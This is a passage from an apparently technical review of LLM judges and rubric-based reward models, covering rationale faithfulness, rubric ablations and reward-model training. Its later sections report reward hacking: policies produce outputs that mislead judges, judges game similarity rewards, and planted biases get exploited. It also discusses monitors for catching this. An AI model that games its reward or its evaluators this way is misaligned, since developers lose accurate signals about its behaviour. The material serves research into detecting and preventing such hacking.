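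They found few correct answers with flawed solutions on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. A model will almost never guess the answer to such a problem, so a correct answer is good evidence of a correct solution. But a judge choosing between two responses will be right half the time by guessing, so training that rewards only correct verdicts will often reinforce bad reasoning. Wrong verdicts almost always came with flawed critiques.

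Here, a critique counts as "flawed" if Gemini 2.5 Pro decided that it didn't sufficiently resemble the human critique. On 49 critiques that the team had labelled by hand, this method was right 92% of the time. When Gemini judged whether a critique was sound without seeing a human one, it was right only 73% of the time.

The rates depend heavily on how they are measured. Lai and colleagues, who call the same fault spurious correctness, report only 12.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on HelpSteer3, less than half the other team's figure. They used Gemini 3 Pro both to grade the rationales and to produce the reference reasons, which it merged from human reviews for HelpSteer3 and wrote from scratch for two datasets that had only verdicts. Gemini 3 Pro's own rationales had the lowest rate of any model, 5.6% on HelpSteer3 and under 2% on the other two datasets, as one might expect when its own reasons were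 the reference. The gaps between other companies' models are probably more informative. GPT-OSS-120B was slightly more accurate than GPT-5 with extended reasoning on HelpSteer3, but its reasons failed to match in 38% of correct verdicts, compared with 12% for GPT-5.

### Clinicians and judges looking for omissions

Medicine is a harder test because omissions can be dangerous and are difficult to spot. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) had three models judge whether answers to patients' questions were complete. They compared the results with clinicians' annotations in two datasets, HealthBench and MedExpert. In MedExpert, clinicians had listed what each of 540 answers left out and how much harm the omission could do.

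In 8,725 cases, the judge and the clinician both found the answer incomplete. They gave the same core reason in only 24.6% of these, overlapping reasons in 45.2%, and entirely different ones in 30.2%. For an answer about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician objected that it didn't warn against weights that could drop on the abdomen. The judge's explanation was that the answer lacked advice on when to stop and seek care, and a warning about conditions such as pre-eclampsia. If a developer used that explanation to improve the answer, the new version would still lack the warning about dropped weights.

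The judge's points about pregnancy aren't obviously wrong, and another clinician might have raised them. The comparison favours the judges in one respect, because a judge got full credit for including the clinician's reason no matter how many others it added. Even so, it gave the clinician's core reason only a quarter of the time.

Part of the explanation is that the judges were poor at the task. They distinguished complete answers from incomplete ones no better, or only slightly better, than chance (an AUC of 0.49 to 0.66), so many of the shared verdicts were probably coincidences. When a judge called an answer incomplete and the clinician didn't, the judge had usually objected to a gap the clinician considered inessential.

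The method has two weaknesses. It used GPT-5 Mini, which was also one of the three judges, to check whether the reasons matched. On HealthBench, clinicians wrote the criteria but GPT-4.1 graded whether the answers met them, so the "clinician" verdicts there came partly from a model.

*HEART* (2026), a benchmark of emotional-support conversations, is more encouraging. When people and model judges agreed on the better reply, their explanations matched on the coded themes 68% of the time. But a theme that both left out counted as a match. If people and judges each independently mentioned a theme a fifth of the time, they would match on it 68% of the time by chance (0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68). Also, only the judges had the benchmark's rubric.

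### Rewarding judges for people's reasons

If training on verdicts alone lets bad reasons through, developers can reward the reasons too. Wang, Liu and colleagues multiply two scores:

$$R = R_{\text{rationale}} \times R_{\text{outcome}}$$

R<sub>outcome</sub> is 1 if the judge's verdict agrees with the experts' and 0 otherwise. R<sub>rationale</sub> measures how well its reasons match theirs, with more credit for putting the matching reasons first:

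$$R_{\text{rationale}} = \frac{1}{|H|} \sum_{k} P_k \, m_k$$

Here m<sub>k</sub> is 1 if the judge's *k*th reason matches a human point and 0 if it doesn't, and P<sub>k</sub> is the share of its first *k* reasons that match. Suppose the experts made four points. A judge whose first and third reasons match gets (1 + 2/3)/4, or about 0.42. If the matches come third and fourth, it gets (1/3 + 2/4)/4, or about 0.21. A wrong verdict reduces the reward to zero, however many reasons match.

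This made judges more accurate than training on verdicts alone did, and it brought their reasons closer to the experts'. The larger of the two trained judges, Qwen3-30B-A3B, scored 87.1% on RM-Bench, a test of subtle differences between responses, and 82.0% on JudgeBench. The same model trained only on verdicts scored 84.9% and 75.7%. The effect on rationale consistency was more uneven.

| Training | HelpSteer3 | Creative writing |
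|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1% | 23.9% |
| Verdicts only | 21.1% | 16.8% |
| Verdicts and reasons | 37.2% | 25.3% |

The gain was 12 points on HelpSteer3, the source of the training data, but only 1.4 points on creative writing. Training only on verdicts made the reasons worse on both, and raised from 18% to 62% the share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other. Training on reasons as well almost eliminated reasons of this kind. An auditor would find less and less to check in the output of a judge trained only on verdicts, even as its verdicts improved.

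Wang, Wang and colleagues instead add a bonus to the reward when the verdict is correct and the critique resembles a human one. Human critiques are expensive, so they also trained a small model to predict the bonus where none existed. Across seven benchmarks, the bonus raised a 7B judge's average accuracy from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper gives the second figure as 64.8%, but its own seven scores average 63.4%.)

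*EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 12,000 human critiques to train a model to list the key points that a good critique of a particular pair of responses should cover. It trains another model to mark whether the judge's critique covers each point correctly, misses it or gets it wrong. These marks add to the reward for a correct verdict. When all the judge's attempts at a comparison reach the wrong verdict, the system shows it the key points and, using the marks, what one attempt got wrong, but not the right verdict, and lets it try again.

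Judges trained this way averaged 69.2% on seven benchmarks with one underlying model and 70.3% with the other, compared with 65.9% and 67.4% for judges trained on verdicts alone. With the larger model, removing the reward for covering key points raised the share of correct verdicts with unreliable critiques from 17% to 26%. The Qwen team's multiplied reward did no better overall than training on verdicts in the same comparison, but Li and colleagues could apply it only to the 12,000 examples with human critiques, while training on verdicts used all 60,000.

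The key points would help an auditor because they state what the judge should have identified. But the finished judge works without them, so an auditor would see only its critique and verdict, and would have to go back to the training system to check the standard it learned.

### Whether people's reasons are the right target

People's stated reasons can be incomplete or unfaithful. *Judge AI* (2026) compares GPT with court judges who had decided an appeal in an earlier experiment. Sympathy for the defendant seemed to influence the court judges, but they avoided mentioning it in their explanations. Three of them wrote reasons for upholding the conviction and then reversed it. A model trained to reproduce such explanations would also learn to leave sympathy out of them.

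Processing the human reasons can lose more information. In one HelpSteer3 conversation, a user insisted that "Geoffrey Hurd" had admitted to being hypnotised by Margaret Thatcher. Her ministers included Geoffrey Howe and Douglas Hurd, and one annotator pointed out that the name should be Douglas. GPT-5 discarded this correction as extraneous when it split the annotators' reasons into points. Later, as a judge, GPT-5 criticised one response for turning to Howe rather than Douglas Hurd. The objection was sound but matched none of the three remaining human points. GPT-5 still scored 100% because its other reasons covered all three, but a judge that made this objection instead of one of those points would have scored lower. The process also drops remarks that contradict each other, so the annotators seem more united than they were.

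Several good reasons can also support the same verdict. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) asked the same annotators whether a statement followed from a text and, separately, from an image. In 170 cases where the pattern of disagreement shifted between the two, annotators kept their answer 391 times and gave a different reason in 157 of those. The evidence had changed, so a new reason was often appropriate. But requiring a reason to match the one a person gave on one occasion is too strict a test of whether it is sound.

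Lai and colleagues acknowledge this problem but think it matters little in practice, because the strongest models mostly converge on the reference reasons. That argument is weak when another model wrote or merged the references, because models can agree with each other without agreeing with people. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three model judges rated how comprehensive legal reasoning was. They agreed with one another far more than three human annotators did (0.41 against 0.09, where 0 is chance), yet each judge's scores correlated only weakly with the human average (0.16 to 0.33). The humans hardly agreed among themselves, so no judge could have tracked their average very closely, but the models' agreement still doesn't show that they were right.

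### Plausible reasons without faithful ones

The more serious worry for an auditor is that a judge could learn to give the reasons experts give while still reaching its verdicts the same way as before. The training studies all measure whether the judge's reasons resemble reference reasons, which is a form of plausibility. They don't establish that those reasons produced the verdict.

Failures in training suggest that the worry is justified. When Wang, Liu and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted them. It had learned to produce human-like reasons without using them to decide. Multiplying the score for reasons by the verdict score stops the judge from gaining reward from such contradictions, but a judge could still choose a response for its length and then list the experts' objections to the other one. Wang, Wang and colleagues saw judges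 game the similarity score directly, first by writing far too many criticisms and later by repeating the same one.

Some evidence points the other way. Lai and colleagues trained the same policy separately with two judges of almost equal accuracy, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B. On HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had reasons that didn't match the ones people gave, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed on tests of general ability even as its reward rose. Only the verdicts reach the policy, so the reasons must have carried some information about how each judge would decide on new responses.

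Across the judges used for training, the share of cases with both a correct verdict and reasons matching those people gave correlated with the policy's later performance at 0.92 to 0.96, while accuracy alone correlated at 0.22 to 0.38. There were only a handful of judges, most of them variants of two models, so one policy's collapse could account for much of the difference. A generally better judge may also give better reasons and better verdicts without one causing the other. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found that models with more plausible explanations tended to have more faithful ones, but it warns that its sample was small.

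A mismatch with expert reasons is therefore a useful warning about a judge, while a match is much weaker evidence that the judge can be trusted. Researchers could run the label-swapping tests before and after training on human reasons to see whether it makes rationales more faithful. They could also train for faithfulness directly. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) criticises existing methods because they align explanations with outside "gold" labels rather than with the model's own decisions. Its training made models better at predicting what would influence their answers, raising the correlation between predicted and actual influence from near zero to over 0.66.

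## What changes when the rubric or the reasoning is removed

Researchers can test what a part of the judge's record does by removing it and running the judge again. If the new judgments match people's less often or are less consistent with each other, the part was helping. This test measures how much the part adds to accuracy or stability, which can be very different from how much it adds to legibility.

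Suppose the ibuprofen judge gives the same verdicts with and without its rubric. Then the rubric adds nothing to its accuracy, perhaps because the model already looks for the same three things. But without the rubric, a pharmacist would have nothing to read and object to. By contrast, several pages of reasoning could make the judge much more accurate without showing a reader what decided the verdict.

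### Criteria, a reference answer and reasoning

*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada, 2025) removed parts of the judging setup separately and together. GPT-4o scored responses from 1 to 5 on BIGGEN-Bench, a benchmark with hand-written criteria for nine kinds of task. The full prompt also included a reference answer as an example of a response worth 5. The judge either wrote feedback before its score or gave only the score. The table shows how well the average of five scores correlated with human scores, where 1 is perfect.

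| Prompt contains | With reasoning | Score only |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria and reference answer | 0.666 | 0.664 |
| Criteria only | 0.638 | 0.641 |
| Reference answer only | 0.591 | 0.570 |
| Neither | 0.487 | 0.422 |

When the prompt contained criteria, reasoning made almost no difference. Reasoning helped most when the judge had neither criteria nor a reference answer, probably because the judge then had to work out its own standard. Even so, a judge that reasoned without either did much worse than one that had criteria but wrote no reasoning.

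Averaging five scores hides some of the benefit of reasoning. When the judge had no criteria and gave a single score, the correlation was 0.571 with reasoning and 0.507 without. With criteria and a reference answer, reasoning still made no difference.

Reasoning also made the scores more stable. When the judge had no criteria, reasoning raised agreement among the five scores from 0.818 to 0.909, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the correlation with human scores rose by only 0.02, so most of the added stability didn't make the scores more accurate. Han and Kim's rewritten clauses had the same limitation.

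Some of the rubric's text may have little effect on the judge's scores. Yamauchi and colleagues found that the judge's scores correlated most strongly with human scores when the rubric described scores of 1 and 5 but not 2, 3 or 4. An auditor could spend a long time studying how the rubric distinguishes a 3 from a 4 when that wording barely affects the result.

GPT-4o, a 2024 model, was the only model in the reasoning comparison. The team's other judge, Llama 3.1 70B, depended more on the prompt, and its correlation fell from 0.641 to 0.346 without criteria or a reference answer.

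### Newer judges and closer comparisons

Newer models also seem to need little reasoning when told what to look for. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, mark 600 answers to very difficult exam questions as correct or incorrect. Reducing the models' reasoning effort from medium to low changed accuracy by an average of 0.1 percentage points. More detailed prompts also barely changed accuracy, and the choice of model mattered more than either reasoning effort or prompt detail. More detailed prompts did make the judges stricter. Accepting a wrong answer accounted for 81.3% of their errors with the shortest prompt and 52.4% with the longest.

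This was an easy test of judging without much reasoning, because the judges were given the correct answer and mostly had to compare two answers. Low effort still allows some reasoning. The researchers also took most of the "true" verdicts from agreement among the judges, which makes the judges look more accurate.

Removing reasoning completely is difficult. *Thinking Inertia* (2026), which covers more than 570,000 outputs from six models, reports that models keep thinking when told not to. Conversely, one small Qwen3 model often skipped its reasoning when researchers had switched it on. A comparison labelled "with and without reasoning" may therefore understate the difference reasoning makes.

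*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested thirteen judges on pairs of answers, with each pair shown in both orders. A consistent judge should prefer the same answer whichever comes first. The easy comparisons used answers from six models of very different ability, and most judges became less consistent when told to give a verdict without an explanation. The hard comparisons used answers from a single capable model. On these, Qwen3-30B's consistency worsened by 52% without an explanation, while a few strong judges, such as DeepSeek-V3, held steady or improved.

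The hard comparisons resemble training more closely than the easy ones do, because in training the judge has to distinguish between several responses from the same policy. Even the most consistent judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was inconsistent on 25% of the hard pairs, compared with 7% of the easy ones. When a judge wrote one rubric per question and used it for every pair, its preferences changed with the order of the responses 16.1% less often, and contradictions in its overall rankings fell by 11.0%. Feng and colleagues conclude that judges without a rubric shift their criteria from one pair to the next.

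These measures don't use human labels, and a judge that always chose the longer answer would score perfectly on them. But the results fit Yamauchi and colleagues' findings. Explicit criteria help most judges, and written reasoning matters more when the judge is weak or has no criteria.

### Policies trained against the judge

All these experiments used fixed responses. In training, the responses change because the optimiser pushes the policy towards whatever the judge overrates. This can lead to reward hacking, where the policy gains reward by exploiting flaws in the reward model instead of answering better.

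Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale (2026) tested both rubrics and reasoning under these conditions in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They treated GPT-OSS-120B as the reference judge and used its scores, from 0 to 9, to train smaller judges. Some learned to output only a score, while others also learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning (distillation). The team then trained three small policies against these judges and had the reference judge score the policies' responses to 1,000 new prompts.

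For the rubric test, the reference judge wrote a rubric for each prompt, and the team gave these rubrics to a 14B judge that didn't reason. The rubrics raised an untrained judge's agreement with the reference judge from 41.7 to 60.9, where 100 is perfect, and a trained judge's from 87.8 to 89.7. The gain was much smaller after training, presumably because the judge had already learned most of what was in the rubrics.

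| Trained judge | Agreement with reference judge | Policies' scores from reference judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only | 87.8 | rose, then fell |
| 14B, score only, with rubrics | 89.7 | rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning without distillation | 86.0 | rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning with distillation | 89.3 | kept rising |

Every policy ended with high scores from the judge that had trained it. The 14B judge with rubrics and the 8B judge with distilled reasoning agreed with the reference judge almost equally well on fixed responses. But policies trained with the 14B judge hacked the reward, while those trained with the 8B judge kept improving on the reference judge's scores. As in Lai and colleagues' experiment, judges with similar accuracy were not equally reliable in training.

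The amount of reasoning also mattered. Judges distilled from reasoning that averaged 43 tokens led to worse reward hacking than judges that averaged 200 tokens. Policies trained on either kind of judge scored lower than policies trained on judges that wrote nearly 1,000 tokens.

The high scores that made reasoning look successful came from outputs that misled the reference judge, as Liu and colleagues found when they read the responses. One policy used the same strategy in more than 100 responses that the team checked by hand, and the strategy still worked after the team added rules to the reference judge's prompt. The outputs also misled GPT-4.1, the judge for a popular benchmark on which a policy built on an 8B model beat the baseline model in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons and ranked above Gemini 2.5. The distilled judges may have copied the reference judge so closely that they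 shared its weaknesses, in which case training against them would have taught the policies to exploit both kinds of judge.

The judges with rubrics gave a single overall score without reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show how well separate verdicts on each criterion, or a rubric combined with reasoning, would have resisted the same pressure.

### Criteria that only the training judge accepts

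Separate verdicts at least make it easier to see what is going wrong. In this invented example, two judges give an ibuprofen response the same reward but disagree on every criterion.

| Criterion | Weight | Training judge | Stronger judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the interaction risk | 5 | no | yes |
| Advises asking a pharmacist or doctor | 3 | yes | no |
| Stays under 150 words | 2 | yes | no |
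| Reward | | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The verdicts show that the training judge accepted two criteria that the stronger judge rejected, even though the total scores suggest perfect agreement. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls the share of such criteria the overclaim fraction, which here is two out of three.

The team, mostly at Scale AI, trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, grade the policy's responses to prompts from other benchmarks. On difficult medical conversations, Sonnet's score for the largest policy peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the score from Sonnet fell about 22 points from its peak.

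Late in training, GPT-4o-mini accepted and Sonnet rejected about 40% of the medical criteria and 37% of the science criteria. Sonnet alone accepted at most 3.1% of criteria, so the judges weren't just disagreeing at random. The breakdown also showed that the medical policy was weakest at taking account of the user's context, where Sonnet accepted under a third of the criteria, compared with about half of the clinical ones.

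A constant difference in strictness between the judges couldn't explain why one's scores rose while the other's fell. But Sonnet can also be wrong, and its errors might have changed as the responses changed.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, looked more closely at what the policy was learning at each stage. They compared saved versions of the policy 25 steps apart and found the criteria that the training judge had newly accepted. They then checked how many of these a panel of three stronger judges unanimously rejected:

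$$E(t) = \frac{\sum w\, N_t\, J_t}{\sum w\, N_t}$$

The sums run over all criteria and prompts, and *w* is a criterion's weight. N<sub>t</sub> is 1 if the training judge accepts the criterion at step *t* but didn't at the previous check, and J<sub>t</sub> is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. If the policy has just gained credit on ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 0.4.

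With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical prompts and from 63% to 75% on science prompts. By the end, most of the policy's new credit was for criteria that no judge on the panel marked as met. With GPT-OSS-120B, the rate didn't climb, staying between 15% and 28%. That is much better, but a judge that works well in one training run may fail in another. GPT-OSS-120B was also the reference judge that Liu and colleagues' policies learned to mislead.

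The judges in this study wrote an explanation for each verdict, and the explanations proved useful. Mahmoud and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the rubric text and both sides' explanations for 53,447 wrongly credited criteria, and grouped its descriptions of what had gone wrong into three types:

- In 36% of cases, the training judge accepted a response that met only part of a criterion, such as naming a risk without giving the required advice.
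- In 35%, it credited something the response only implied. It might count "be careful with this medicine" as advice to see a pharmacist.
- In 29%, it accepted a loose match, such as a general mention of side effects where the criterion required a specific interaction.

The proportions were similar for both training judges, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors. A developer could respond by splitting compound criteria or telling the judge not to credit anything unstated. The explanations helped to sort the errors, whatever their real causes, after the verdicts and the panel had located them.

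### Training on part of the rubric

Yang and colleagues also dropped a random share of the rubric's criteria from the reward at each training step, so that the policy couldn't rely on any one criterion being present. They scored all 16 responses to a prompt with the same reduced rubric, which kept the scores comparable.

Averaged over many steps, this doesn't change which responses the reward favours, but it adds noise. If each criterion has a probability *f* of being dropped, the variance it adds to a response's lead over its group is

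$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

where w<sub>k</sub> is the weight of criterion *k* and δ<sub>k</sub> is how far the response's verdict on it is above or below the group's average. Suppose one response owes its lead to a single criterion worth 5 points, and another has the same lead from five criteria worth 1 point each. With equal values of δ, the variance is five times as large for the first. Training should therefore be slower to reinforce a trick that satisfies one criterion than a broad improvement, though Yang and colleagues present this only as intuition.

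Dropping about half the criteria raised the score Sonnet gave the largest policy late in training from 28.2 to 30.1 on medical prompts and from 50.4 to 57.4 on science prompts. The overclaim fraction fell from 40% to 37% on medical prompts and from 37% to 30% on science prompts, so most of the overclaiming remained. Dropping 60% of the medical criteria gave slightly worse results than dropping none. Dropping similar criteria together worked better than dropping them independently. If two criteria repeat the same requirement and each independently has a 50% chance of being dropped, the requirement disappears only a quarter of the time.

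This method makes individual rewards a little harder to audit, because the full rubric no longer shows which criteria counted at a given step. But the judge still gives a verdict on every criterion, and the prompt's identifier and the step number determine which criteria the system drops. A developer who keeps those details can reconstruct any reward exactly.

### Judging the same responses without the rubric

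Overclaiming is the judge's error, so a stronger judge can reduce it. But comparing verdicts under the same rubric won't reveal whether the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues looked for such omissions by having their panel judge without the rubric.

They used the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B, the better of their two training judges. The panel of three models preferred the trained policy's responses on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubric, but preferred the original policy's on 78.4% when judging overall quality without it. On scales from 1 to 7, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

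This may be because about 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things a response should contain, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% was on checking that claims were true or that something was absent. Listing the facts a medical answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. During training, the share of "should contain" criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell slightly.

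A readable rubric helped here, because anyone could have counted the criteria and seen the imbalance before training. However, the panel's judgements without a rubric aren't a neutral standard, since they may reflect the models' own biases, including one toward shorter answers, and nobody can read the standard behind them. They are useful mainly as a sign that someone should compare the responses.

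### Auditing while the policy trains

Neither a written rubric nor written reasoning guarantees a sound reward once a policy is trained against it. Auditing the rubric and a sample of rationales before training covers only the responses the policy produces at that point. The auditor also needs responses from throughout training, along with a stronger judge's verdicts on each criterion.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a rubric-based judge by adding a bonus of 0.5 for an irrelevant feature, such as particular words or self-praise. The rubric stayed the same, so reading it couldn't have revealed the bonus. In six of eight training runs, the policy learned to exploit the bias, and its total reward climbed while the score without the bonus stalled or fell. Exploitation began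 at step 68 in the earliest case and step 478 in the latest. It tended to start sooner when the feature already appeared more often in good responses, because training rewarded the feature and the quality together.

The harm showed up in other tests. Training on medical prompts without a planted bias raised a policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while a policy trained with the bias towards self-praise scored 36.1.

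The hacking was easier to detect by comparing responses over time. Automated monitors that examined each step separately missed it in three of the six runs, and showing them the total score didn't help. An AI agent that compared early and late responses detected it in all six, and its estimates of when the hacking began were off by an average of 20 steps. A steady increase in self-praise is hard to miss, even though a single self-praising response may only look odd.

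Regrading responses with stronger judges is expensive, and Mahmoud and colleagues offer a cheaper warning sign. They put the rubric in the policy's own prompt, collected its responses, and measured how much less likely the policy was to write the same responses without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to do what the rubric asks without seeing it. In all four of their main runs, the measure correlated closely with the panel's scores (0.91 to 0.97). With the weak judge, it stopped improving partway through training, at about the same time as the panel's scores, while the training judge's scores kept rising. But it measures only how well the policy has learned to follow the rubric, so it can't detect faults the rubric doesn't cover.

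## Principles written by the judge for each query

Some judges write new criteria, usually called principles, for each query. These are as explicit as a rubric, but like reasoning, they apply to a single query, and usually nobody reads them before they affect the reward. Such a judge might score responses to the ibuprofen question on "explains the interaction (50%), tells the reader what to do next (30%), uses clear language (20%)". It would write a different list for a question about a sprained ankle.

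The survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues sorts rubric-based reward models by whether people, another model or the reward model itself writes the criteria. What the writer had seen before writing them matters more to an auditor.

### What the writer has seen

| Kind of rubric | What its writer sees | Example of a criterion |
|---|---|---|
| General | The range of queries it will cover | Warns of dangerous drug interactions |
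| Query-only | One query | Says that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure |
| Response-aware | One query and the responses to it | Explains the interaction in a professional tone |

Bai and colleagues' 16 principles about harmlessness are a general rubric. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses query-only rubrics. One model writes a rubric from the query, and a second model, the judge, uses it to compare two responses. The two models take turns training. The rubric writer gets a reward of 1 if the judge picks the response people preferred, and 0 otherwise. People's preferences therefore shape how it writes, but it can't predict which of two new responses a criterion will favour, because its only input is the query.

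*CDRRM* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses response-aware rubrics. To produce training examples, a large model lists the strengths and faults of a preferred response and a rejected one, then writes the short rubric that best explains the preference. The team discards a rubric if a judge using it doesn't pick the preferred response. A smaller model learns from about 3,000 of these examples. When it is used, it sees both responses but isn't told which one people prefer.

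### Criteria that fit either verdict

A judge may already favour one of the responses when it writes a response-aware rubric. The rubric would then be a justification of the verdict, even though it comes first in the text. Suppose one ibuprofen response is formal and the other is chatty. A judge that favours the formal one might write "keeps a professional tone", while a judge that favours the chatty one might write "is warm and easy to follow". Both criteria are reasonable, so a reader who saw only one of them would have no reason to object.

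Qiu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Rationale Matters*, warn that judges may learn to do this when training rewards only the verdict. This is plausible because, in experiments by Cox and colleagues, a probe could often predict a model's answer before the model had written any reasoning.

Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, provide evidence of how easily one model can write criteria for either side. They had two small open models each write 16 response-aware rubrics for each of 5,000 pairs of responses. The same model then judged the pair under each rubric, and the researchers measured the margin:

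$$m(r) = \log p(\text{preferred} \mid r) - \log p(\text{rejected} \mid r)$$

Here *r* is the rubric, and the two probabilities are the model's chances of choosing the response people preferred and the one they rejected. A positive margin means the model favours the right response. Kawabata and Sugawara needed pairs for which at least one rubric made the margin positive and higher than it was without a rubric, and at least one made it negative and lower than it was without one. Of the 5,000 pairs, 4,903 (98%) qualified with Tulu3-8B and 4,648 (93%) with Qwen3-8B.

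The experiment shows that a judge could nearly always find criteria to suit a verdict it already favoured, so a sensible-looking response-aware rubric is weak evidence that the judge applied a standard it would have applied to other responses. It doesn't show that judges choose their criteria this way. The models were also small, and any change to the prompt might have altered some of their verdicts.

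### Too many rubrics to read

Reading the rubrics a judge writes during training takes much longer than reviewing one general rubric beforehand. Suppose a developer trains a policy on 10,000 prompts three times, generating new responses each time. If the judge writes eight response-aware rubrics for each set of responses, it will write a total of 240,000. At a minute each, reading them would take 4,000 hours.

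The auditor could read a random sample instead. If 300 sampled rubrics contain no faults, the true rate of faulty rubrics is probably below 1%. But 1% of 240,000 rubrics is 2,400, and a sample of 300 could easily miss a criterion that does harm only in questions about overdoses. The auditor would also have to check whether the judge treats similar queries alike, whereas a single rubric would at least set the same written criteria for all of them.

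Query-only rubrics are easier to manage. A developer could have a model write all 10,000 before training, then store them, search them for odd requirements and correct the bad ones. The judge would also apply the same criteria to every response to a prompt.

### How DeepSeek's judge works

The best-known method for training a judge to write its own principles is Self-Principled Critique Tuning, from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and Tsinghua University. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, used it to turn Gemma-2-27B, an open model from Google, into a judge called DeepSeek-GRM-27B. The judge works in four steps:

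1. It reads the query, all the responses and a prompt containing four general criteria: following instructions, usefulness, level of detail and relevance.
2. It writes principles for this query, each with a percentage weight.
3. It writes a critique that compares the responses.
4. It gives each response a whole-number score from 1 to 10.

The paper writes the second and third steps as

$$\{p_i\} \sim p_\theta(x, \{y_i\}), \qquad C \sim r_\theta(x, \{y_i\}, \{p_i\})$$

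where *x* is the query, the *y*<sub>i</sub> are the responses, the *p*<sub>i</sub> are the principles and *C* is the critique, which includes the scores. The responses appear in the first expression, so the principles are response-aware. Both expressions have the same parameters θ, because one model does both jobs. No formula applies the weights. The judge writes them down and then gives an overall score.

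The first of two training phases teaches the format by example. An older DeepSeek model judged each training query three times, and the team discarded attempts that reached the wrong verdict and queries the model got right every time. For some examples, the prompt also told the model which response was best. The model then wrote principles and a critique for an answer it already knew, which would worry an auditor. Liu, Wang and colleagues noticed that the critiques in these examples sometimes took shortcuts, especially on reasoning tasks.

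The second phase is reinforcement learning. The judge writes principles, a critique and scores, and gets a reward of +1 if the best response has the highest score and −1 if it doesn't. When there is only one response, its score has to match the correct label. The reward doesn't directly measure the quality of the principles, so they improve only to the extent that better ones lead to better verdicts.

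### Several rubrics for one reward

To improve accuracy, the team runs the judge up to 32 times on the same responses, shuffling their order, and adds up the scores. Each run produces its own principles. In one example, the judge compares a correct and a faulty program for computing a number sequence.

| Run | Principles and weights | Faulty program | Correct program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right sequence 40%, base cases 20%, loop logic 20%, output format 20% | 8 | 8 |
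| 2 | Right sequence 40%, readability 30%, edge cases 20%, efficiency 10% | 5 | 9 |
| 3 | As in run 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Total | | 20 | 27 |

The first run wrongly reported a mistake in the correct program, but the other two runs' scores outweighed its score. The total is more reliable than any single score but harder to explain, because it combines two sets of weights and three critiques that disagree about the code.

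Even within a run, the principles the judge writes may not determine the score. In runs 1 and 3, the judge wrote specific principles and used them to discuss the programs, but then scored the programs on the prompt's four general criteria. In run 3, the correct program got 10 for following instructions, 10 for usefulness, 9 for detail, 10 for relevance and 10 overall. The 40% weight on the right sequence had no visible role in these scores.

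The team also trained a second reward model to predict whether a run's principles and critique were right, and kept only the runs it rated highest. The second model scored run 1 at −15.8 and the other two at 1.3 and 1.7. This works well, but the second model is a scalar reward model, so it gives no reasons for the scores that determine which principles are used.

### How much the principles help

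Liu, Wang and colleagues tested the judge with parts of the method removed. The figures are averages over four sets of benchmark results.

| Version of the judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method, one run | 69.9% |
| No principles, one run | 67.5% |
| First training phase only, one run | 68.8% |
| No judging examples in the first phase, one run | 68.7% |
| Full method, 8 runs | 70.6% |
| No principles, 8 runs | 68.0% |
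| Full method, 32 runs | 71.0% |
| 32 runs, filtered by the second reward model | 72.8% |

Having the judge write principles for each query added about two and a half points on average, with a gain of 4 points on one benchmark and just under 2 on the others. Part of the gain might come from the judge writing more text before its verdict, regardless of the text's content.

DeepSeek-GRM's principles also helped GPT-4o, which scored 78.1% on difficult chat comparisons when using them, 75.9% with its own principles and 76.1% with none. So DeepSeek-GRM's principles contain something another judge can use, which could be a good general standard or a hint about which response DeepSeek-GRM preferred.

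One of the paper's failures shows how loosely the weights can constrain the verdict. A user complains that a chatbot's cryptocurrency prices are wrong. One response admits that it has no live data and explains how to look prices up, while the other offers a new table of supposedly current prices. The judge gives 30% of the weight to accurate real-time prices and 15% to updating the table, and in its critique it credits the second response with both. If a response earns the full weight of every principle the judge credits it with, the second wins by 65 to 55. But the judge scored the first response 7 and the second 5, so the printed weights didn't produce its verdict. The paper counts this as an error because the benchmark's label favours the second response, though many people would prefer the honest answer.

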